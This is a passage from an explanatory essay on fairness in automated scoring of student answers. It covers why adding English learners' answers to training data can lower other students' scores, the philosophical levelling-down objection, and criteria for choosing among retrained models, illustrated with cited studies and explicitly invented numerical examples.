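| 50% | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Both groups lose 0.07 points and the gap stays the same. A lower training average can therefore explain why the advantaged group's scores fell, but under this formula it cannot explain a narrower gap.

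The result changes if the model judges one group's work more accurately than the other's. Suppose k is 0.8 for non-English learners and 0.5 for English learners. The same fall in the training average then lowers the average machine score by about 0.04 for non-English learners and 0.09 for English learners, so the gap widens.

Whole-number scores can produce the opposite result. If a stricter model turns some 2s into 1s, the group with more 2s loses more points and the gap narrows, as with GPT-4o's missing sixes. This could explain some of the narrowing in Guo and colleagues' balanced model.

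If the model gives a probability for each score, an evaluator can test this cause without retraining it. With the human scores in the earlier histogram, raising the share of English learners from 15% to 50% reduces the share of 2s in the training data from 36% to 27.5% and increases the share of 0s from 24% to 32.5%. Suppose the new model gives an answer an 8% chance of deserving a 0, a 50% chance of a 1 and a 42% chance of a 2, so the answer gets a 1. The evaluator multiplies each probability by the old share of that score, divides it by the new share, and rescales the results to sum to 100%. The chances become about 5%, 45% and 50%, and the answer gets a 2. If this adjustment restores most of the advantaged group's lost points, the lower training scores probably caused the loss. The adjustment assumes that answers with a given score are alike in the old and new training sets, which is only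 partly true when the added answers use different language.

Lower training scores probably made Jeong and colleagues' models predict lower scores, but added data can lower predictions in other ways too. Badola and colleagues added synthetic essays with higher scores than the real ones, and predictions still fell.

In *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training*, Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023) tried the opposite change, making success more common among minority job applicants in the training data. They used data on 2,501 applicants to train 9,702 models that predicted whether the company had passed each applicant to the next stage. To change the training data, they added copies of successful Black and Hispanic applicants, or synthetic applicants based on them. They measured the adverse impact ratio, which is a minority group's pass rate divided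 by White applicants' pass rate. American guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning of discrimination.

The table gives average results when half of all applicants pass. A training ratio of 1.0 means the groups had equal pass rates in the training data, and 1.4 means the minority applicants' pass rate was 40% higher.

| Information used and training ratio | Accuracy, White | Accuracy, Black | Accuracy, Hispanic | Black–White ratio | Hispanic–White ratio |
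|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires, original data | 0.584 | 0.558 | 0.569 | 0.692 | 0.753 |
| Questionnaires, 1.0 | 0.570 | 0.551 | 0.560 | 0.745 | 0.771 |
| Questionnaires, 1.4 | 0.545 | 0.541 | 0.540 | 0.844 | 0.849 |
| Interviews, original data | 0.622 | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.869 | 0.795 |
| Interviews, 1.0 | 0.625 | 0.628 | 0.636 | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| Interviews, 1.4 | 0.608 | 0.612 | 0.620 | 0.928 | 0.831 |

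With questionnaires and a training ratio of 1.4, the pass rates became more equal, but accuracy fell for all three groups. It fell most for White applicants, which narrowed the performance gap. Because the overall pass rate was fixed, minority applicants could gain places only if White applicants lost them. Calculated from the published ratios and the groups' sizes, the pass rate for White applicants fell from about 60% to 55%, while the rate for everyone else rose from about 44% to 47%.

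Equalising the pass rates in the training data had a much smaller effect, and with interviews it did not reduce average accuracy. Accuracy here means agreement with the company's past decisions, so a less accurate model did not necessarily choose worse employees. Copying existing applicants adds no new information about how to recognise good candidates, whereas adding new answers from English learners might.

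The published version of this study is part of *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The article also proves that algorithms with a built-in limit on group differences have an incentive to infer who belongs to a minority. They can then penalise strong minority candidates who resemble the majority. The proof concerns limits on the algorithm, not added data, but it is a good reason to check the minority group's strongest answers separately.

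Low-scoring data can also make a model worse at ranking work. Rolf and colleagues had 16,965 training images of skin lesions, 7,401 of them from a single study with only benign cases. Leaving that study out raised the AUC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905. The model may have learned to treat the look of that study's images as a sign of a benign lesion, since a uniform fall in predicted risk would not have affected the AUC. Similarly, adding many English learners' answers with almost no 2s could worsen the problem BRIDGE was meant to reduce, and the gap would probably widen.

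### One model for groups with different patterns

The same feature can relate to scores differently in different groups. Suppose each extra word in an answer goes with 0.02 more points for non-English learners but only 0.01 more for English learners, who may need more words to express the same idea. A simple model that cannot tell the groups apart uses one value for both. If answer lengths have the same average and spread in both groups, that value is 0.0185 when English learners make up 15% of the training data and 0.015 when they make up 50%.

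When a student who is not an English learner writes an answer 20 words longer than average, the model should add 0.40 points. It adds 0.37 with the first mix and 0.30 with the second. It also scores short answers from the same group too high, so the group's average may not change. This problem shows up as errors that rise with a feature such as length in one group and fall with it in the other.

A larger model might learn both patterns. Hong and colleagues suggest that large neural networks have enough capacity to do so, which would explain why the added photographs did not hurt any group's scores. But 200 training answers may be too few for a model of any size to separate the patterns.

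An evaluator can test whether the groups' answers interfere with each other by training one model on the 170 non-English learners' answers alone and another on those answers plus the 100 from English learners. If the first model scores non-English learners' answers more accurately in repeated runs, the added answers are reducing accuracy for that group. If a more flexible model removes the difference, the original model was too simple.

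Separate models are useful for this test, but they are not always a good solution. Chen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that using a separate model for each group raised both groups' error rates, because each model had fewer examples to learn from. Hickman and colleagues note that using separate models is also likely to be illegal in American hiring.

Data from a different setting can cause similar problems. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) measured how accuracy changed when researchers added whole sources of hospital records, such as emergency or planned admissions. For Asian patients, accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations. The largest fall, 4.2 percentage points, came when their share of the data had slightly increased. Their share never changed by more than 0.4 points, so differences between the sources are a more likely explanation than the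 change in share. Adding English learners' answers from another district or an older test could have the same effect on a scoring model.

### Errors in the added scores or texts

Adding English learners' answers to the training data can quickly increase the share of scores that are too low because of harsh raters. Suppose 55% of English learners' answers deserve at least 1 point, and raters wrongly take a point off a quarter of these. If 30 of the 200 answers in a baseline set come from English learners, about 2% of all the training scores are too low. Adding 70 more answers from English learners raises that to about 5%.

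*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment on this kind of error in medical images. The researchers labelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained ten models on these labels and ten on the correct ones, and tested them all on correct labels. When the groups were hard to tell apart, the wrong labels had no statistically significant effect, because the model could learn the right pattern from the other group. When the groups were easy to tell apart, accuracy fell for the mislabelled group. In one case it also fell for the correctly labelled group, possibly because the model had learned a separate pattern for each group from less data.

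The harm appeared only when a classifier could distinguish the groups with an AUC of at least 0.9. Wang and colleagues' figure of about 80% for English learners is below that level. This is limited reassurance, because the wrong labels in the harmless cases were a small share of the whole dataset, while English learners supply half of the answers in a balanced training set.

Developers can test directly whether wrong scores were the cause by having experts re-score the added answers, training a second model on the corrected scores and comparing it with the first. If wrong scores were the cause, the second model should give higher scores to correct answers with learner grammar, including those by native speakers who make similar mistakes. For synthetic answers, raters should score a random sample without knowing which score the developers requested. Developers can also train one model with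 synthetic answers and another with the same number of real answers that have the same scores. If only the synthetic answers lower the advantaged group's scores, the cause is in the generated texts or their assigned scores.

### When several causes act together

Added data can raise scores for one reason and lower them for another, so one comparison may not be enough. Suppose the developers of the spoon question train several versions of the model and find these changes from the baseline:

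| Change to the training set | Average, non-English learners | Average, English learners |
|---|---|---|
| 70 English learners' answers replace 70 others | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| 70 English learners' answers added | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| 70 low-scoring answers from other students added | −0.04 | −0.03 |

Replacement narrows the gap by 0.15 points, and 0.10 of that comes from lower scores for students who aren't English learners. Their scores fall 0.06 points more when the added answers replace theirs than when theirs stay in the training data, so displacement probably explains that 0.06. The other 0.04 probably comes from the low scores of the added answers, since adding low-scoring answers by other students has the same effect.

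English learners gain 0.06 points when the added answers come from their own group but lose 0.03 when low-scoring answers from other students are added instead. The difference of 0.09 suggests that the model learned something useful from English learners' wording. With 300 of their answers in the test set and the same assumptions as before, the standard error of each change is about 0.03, so the loss of 0.03 could be chance, but the difference of 0.09 is harder to explain that way.

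In this example, the developers should keep the new English learners' answers, put the 70 displaced answers back, and adjust the model's probabilities to account for the lower scores in the training data. They can then check whether English learners keep their gain and the other students regain the 0.10 points they lost.

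## Judging whether lower scores for the advantaged group are acceptable

Developers who know why the advantaged group's scores fell can often reverse part of the drop. If some of it remains, they have to decide whether to use the retrained model anyway. The decision depends on whether the old scores were too high and whether anyone else's scores became more accurate.

The table gives three invented results. In each, non-English learners' average falls by 0.10 points and English learners' average stays the same, so the gap narrows by 0.10.

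| | Signed error, non-English learners | Accuracy, English learners |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | from +0.10 to 0 | 0.60, unchanged |
| Trade-off | from 0 to −0.10 | from 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Levelling down | from 0 to −0.10 | 0.60, unchanged |

If the human scores are sound, the correction needs no further justification, because non-English learners lose only points their answers did not earn. In the trade-off, non-English learners now score lower than their answers deserve, but English learners' scores are more accurate. In levelling down, non-English learners are under-scored and nobody benefits.

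Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, count a loss to the better-off group as levelling down when nobody's gain depended on it. By that definition, part of the loss in a trade-off can be levelling down. In the spoon example, non-English learners lost 0.10 points when the new answers replaced some of theirs, but only 0.04 when developers removed nothing. English learners gained slightly more the second way, so their gain did not depend on the other 0.06 points that non-English learners lost.

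### The levelling-down objection

The term "levelling down" comes from a dispute in moral philosophy about whether equality is good in itself. Parfit (1991), in *Equality or priority*, pointed out that if it is, a world where everyone is equally badly off is in one respect better than one where some people are better off. Most people find that hard to accept. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, gives the example of a world in which half the people are blind. Blinding the other half would make everyone equal, but few people would call that an improvement in any respect.

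Mittelstadt and colleagues apply the objection to fairness measures that only compare groups, using cancer screening as their example. If a system misses more cancers in one group than in another, developers can equalise the rates by making it miss more cancers in the other group. The measure improves, but no additional patient gets a diagnosis. A developer whose only target is a smaller gap is acting as if only equality mattered, even if nobody on the team believes that.

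Temkin defends equality by arguing that the objection relies on the principle that one situation cannot be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. He calls this principle the Slogan. He rejects it and holds that undeserved inequality is unfair even where removing it would benefit nobody. But he treats equality as one ideal among several, so he can say that blinding the sighted would be better in terms of equality and still be terrible overall.

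*Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) separates two versions of the objection. The first says that levelling down is not an improvement in any respect. The second says that egalitarians must sometimes recommend it, all things considered. The second version matters more to developers because they have to choose a model, and an egalitarian like Temkin can answer it by giving more weight to the harm than to the equality. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that the objection still limits equality to little weight, at least on one measure of how bad inequality is.

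Parfit also describes egalitarians who think inequality is unjust without thinking it bad in itself. Someone who defends equal error rates could take this view and say that a testing organisation owes its students equal treatment. If that means giving English learners scores no less accurate than other students' scores, the organisation could meet its duty by levelling down, which makes the other students' scores less accurate. If it means giving every student an accurate score, levelling down leaves English learners with the same complaint and gives other students one too.

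The second duty fits testing better, because a score is a report on an answer. Blinding sighted people would at least make people's sight more equal, but under-scoring students doesn't change what they know about heat conduction, so it doesn't make their understanding more equal. A signed error of −0.10 is an error whether the gap is 0.50 or 0.40. This reply depends on the human scores being sound.

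### When the number of places is fixed

Scores can also determine who gets something scarce. Suppose 850 non-English learners and 150 English learners apply for 100 places in an advanced science class, and the school takes the students with the highest scores. If r_A and r_B are the two groups' selection rates,

850 × r_A + 150 × r_B = 100

Because there are only 100 places, any increase in one group's rate has to lower the other's. Under the old model, 94 non-English learners and 6 English learners get places, so the rates are 11.1% and 4.0%. Under the new model, six places move from non-English learners to English learners, so the numbers are 88 and 12 and the rates are 10.4% and 8.0%.

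The new model could produce this result without changing a single English learner's score. If it under-scores some non-English learners near the cut-off, English learners with unchanged scores move up the ranking. On a score report that would be levelling down, but here six students gain a place. (If the model lowered every applicant's score by the same amount, nobody's place would change.)

The school therefore needs to know whether the new model selects the right students. Suppose experts re-score all the applications without knowing who wrote them. If five of the six English learners who gained places belong in the top 100, and only two of the six students they displaced do, the class now has three more students who earned their places. If the figures are reversed, it has three fewer. The selection rates are the same in both cases, so the school can't use them to tell which has happened.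 In the hiring experiment by Hickman and colleagues, pass rates became more equal while agreement with the company's past decisions fell.

A school may have other reasons to admit more English learners. Where the law allows, it can write those reasons into its admission rules and still use accurate scores. It may also be able to open six more places, so that more English learners get in without anyone else losing a place.

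### Meeting a fairness target by lowering results

Levelling down can happen without anyone intending it. In 2022, *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* tested fairness methods on classifiers that recognised attributes such as eyeglasses in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Existing methods, including oversampling and penalties for unequal error rates, narrowed the gap between photographs labelled male and the rest. They also lowered accuracy for both groups, usually more for the group that had done better.

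The researchers attribute this to large neural networks' ability to fit their training images almost perfectly. Error rates on those images are already nearly equal across groups, so a fairness penalty there has little to correct. The gap appears on new images. A method that makes the network worse overall can still narrow that gap, since random guessing gives every group the same true positive rate.

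Their own method created extra training images by blending photographs that shared an attribute. With 10,000 real images, it raised accuracy for the worse-off group from 85.68% to 85.93% and overall accuracy from 89.41% to 89.57%. But the difference in true positive rates between the groups grew from 23.2 to 25.0 percentage points, so a developer looking only at that difference would have rejected the method. The accuracy gains are small, and the explanation applies best to large networks with one consistent label per image. It applies less well to a scoring model trained on 200 answers, because the training set is small and human scores are noisier.

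In a harder version of the experiment, the researchers divided the photographs into four groups by gender and by whether the attribute was present. With 160,000 training images, concentrating the extra images on whichever group was doing worst raised that group's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% but lowered overall accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%. This traded 1.6 percentage points of overall accuracy for a gain of 6.4 points in the worst-off group.

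Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, worked out mathematically when a fairness requirement harms one or both groups. They compared the best possible yes-or-no classifier with the best one that caps the difference between groups in selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates.

If the classifier knows each person's group, the requirement raises the threshold for the advantaged group and lowers it for the disadvantaged group, unless the difference was already within the limit, so the disadvantaged group's selection rate never falls and the advantaged group's never rises. However, a higher selection rate does not mean that the classifier judges the disadvantaged group better. The additional people selected from that group are less likely to be qualified than those already selected, so the share of its selected members who are qualified falls or stays the same.

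Scoring classifiers usually are not given group membership, so they have to change thresholds according to features that are more common in one group. Suppose developers want to narrow the gap in the share of students labelled proficient, and training raises the model's standard for answers in fluent English. The share labelled proficient falls from 40% to 30% among students who are not English learners, and from 15% to 11% among English learners. The gap narrows from 25 percentage points to 19, but fewer students in both groups are labelled proficient.

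The English learners in that 4% write like the other group. Yang and colleagues call such people masked candidates and show that both groups' rates can fall when all the changes are rejections of people who resemble the advantaged group, and rise when all the changes are acceptances of people who resemble the disadvantaged group. Their results assume complete knowledge of the population and an explicit fairness requirement, so they cannot be used to predict what adding English learners' answers will do. But they show that narrowing the gap can leave both groups worse off even when the developers have unlimited data.

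A legal settlement provides a practical example. In 2022, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed with the US Department of Justice to change how it delivers housing advertisements. Meta compares each demographic group's share of an advertisement's views with its share of all recent advertisement views among the users the advertiser could have reached. It then calculates what the settlement calls variance:

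variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but 40% of an advertisement's views go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Among advertisements with at least 1,000 views, the variance must be no more than 10% for 91.7% of advertisements by gender and 81% by estimated race.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company could meet the settlement's variance targets by reducing access. If an advertisement gets 4,000 views from men and 6,000 from women, cutting the women's views to 4,000 brings the variance to zero, and men gain nothing. The formula uses shares, so it ignores the drop in total views. A score gap has the same weakness, because it can narrow when the advantaged group's scores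 fall and the other group's do not rise. The settlement also counts views instead of people, so showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same men would also reduce the variance.

Imana and colleagues then ran pairs of identical advertisements, one with Meta's system and one without. The system reduced variance, but advertisements run with it reached fewer people for the same money. An alternative the researchers call budget-splitting cost less and gave every group more exposure than Meta's system. This suggests that much of the lost reach was avoidable, though it doesn't show that Meta meant to reduce anyone's access.

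### Rules that block levelling down

*The ideal of equal health revisited* reports that some health economists who define fairness as equal health also require that a policy not deliberately reduce some people's health to achieve it. Developers of a scoring model can adopt a similar condition, or choose a target that lowering the advantaged group's scores does not help to meet.

The table compares an old model's errors on the spoon question with those of four invented replacement models. The errors are mean absolute errors, so correcting over-scoring counts as an improvement. Model P has the same errors as the retrained model in the earlier before-and-after table. The overall error is the average of the two groups' errors, weighted by their shares, 85% and 15%.

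| Model | Error, non-English learners | Error, English learners | Difference | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.245 |
| P | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.244 |
| Q | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.219 |
| R | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.208 |
| S | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.450 |

A developer who only wanted equal errors would choose Model S, which is worse than the old model for both groups.

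**No harm.** Write E_g for a model's error on group g. The rule is

E_g(new) ≤ E_g(old) for every group

This condition rules out P and S and permits Q and R, but it does not determine which of Q and R is better. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* builds a similar condition into a medical system that uses different classifiers for different groups where doing so harms nobody. In scoring, separate classifiers could give identical answers different scores depending on the writer's group.

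The rule also preserves any advantage a group had under the old model. Non-English learners may have had a low error of 0.21 partly because they wrote 85% of the training answers. If developers have a fixed budget for human scoring, the rule could stop them from making English learners' scores much more accurate if doing so would make everyone else's slightly less accurate.

**Smallest worst-group error.** *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* recommends judging a model by its error on the group it handles worst:

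choose the model with the smallest value of max(E_A, E_B)

This selects P, whose worst error is 0.32. In a test set with 300 English learners and 1,700 other students, P removes a total of 36 points of error from the English learners' scores and adds 34 to the others'. Total error hardly changes, so the case for P depends on giving extra weight to the group with less accurate scores. Parfit's priority view similarly holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

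However, the rule does not fully block levelling down. A model with errors of 0.32 for both groups would tie with P, although it is much worse for non-English learners and no better for English learners. Developers can prevent this by breaking ties in favour of the model with the lower error for the other group. Mittelstadt and colleagues also discuss setting a minimum level of performance that every group must reach. If no group's error may exceed 0.40, both P and Q pass.

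**Largest minimum relative improvement.** Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, measure how much of the possible improvement each group gets:

relative improvement = (E_g(baseline) − E_g(new)) / (E_g(baseline) − E_g(best))

Here "best" means the lowest error a model of the same type could achieve for a group if it served only that group. Their rule takes the smaller of the two groups' relative improvements under each model, then chooses the model for which that figure is largest. Suppose the lowest possible errors are 0.15 for students who are not English learners and 0.28 for English learners, and the old model is the baseline.

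| Model | Relative improvement, non-English learners | Relative improvement, English learners |
|---|---|---|
| P | −0.33 | 0.75 |
| Q | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| R | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| S | −4.00 | −0.06 |

The rule selects Q, which gives both groups at least a third of their possible improvement. Han and colleagues show how their rule differs from others by predicting North Dakota workers' incomes from their ages. Predictions for non-White workers could improve about ten times as much as those for White workers. A rule that minimised the largest shortfall of either group from its best possible result gave relative improvements of −74% for White workers and 82% for non-White workers. Han and colleagues' rule gave both groups 57%.

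The rule guarantees that no group does worse than the baseline, so the choice of baseline matters. In the income example, the baseline predicted the average for everyone. A scoring model could easily beat that and still be less accurate than the model already in use, so the old model is the better baseline here. The lowest possible error for English learners is also hard to estimate when developers have few of their answers.

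**Positive-sum fairness.** Belhadj, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Positive-Sum Fairness*, argue that a wider gap between groups is not always harmful. They look for changes that increase the total benefit without one group gaining at another's expense. As a formula, this could be

minimise 0.85 × E_A + 0.15 × E_B, with E_g(new) ≤ E_g(old) for every group

This selects R, which has the lowest overall error and gives both groups more accurate scores, although the difference between the groups' errors grows from 0.23 to 0.25. Most of the benefit goes to students who are not English learners, so a programme that collected English learners' answers to score them more accurately might reasonably prefer Q.

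The rules give different results because they address different questions about who should benefit, and more data cannot settle that. All of them rank Q and R above S, and developers who can use either have little reason to accept levelling down. The choice is harder if P is the only alternative to the old model.

Small differences in the table could also be due to chance. If the change in an answer's absolute error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the mean change is about 0.012 for the 1,700 non-English learners and 0.029 for the 300 English learners. P's apparent harm of 0.02 is then less than two standard errors, and R's apparent benefit to English learners is less than one standard error. With an equivalence margin of 0.05, P passes for non-English learners, because the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for their loss is about 0.04.

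Finally, all four rules protect groups rather than individual students. Q could improve 7% of non-English learners' scores by one point and worsen another 5% by one point, and the group's error would still fall by 0.02. Whichever rule the developers used, the students in that 5% need a way to have a person re-score their answers.
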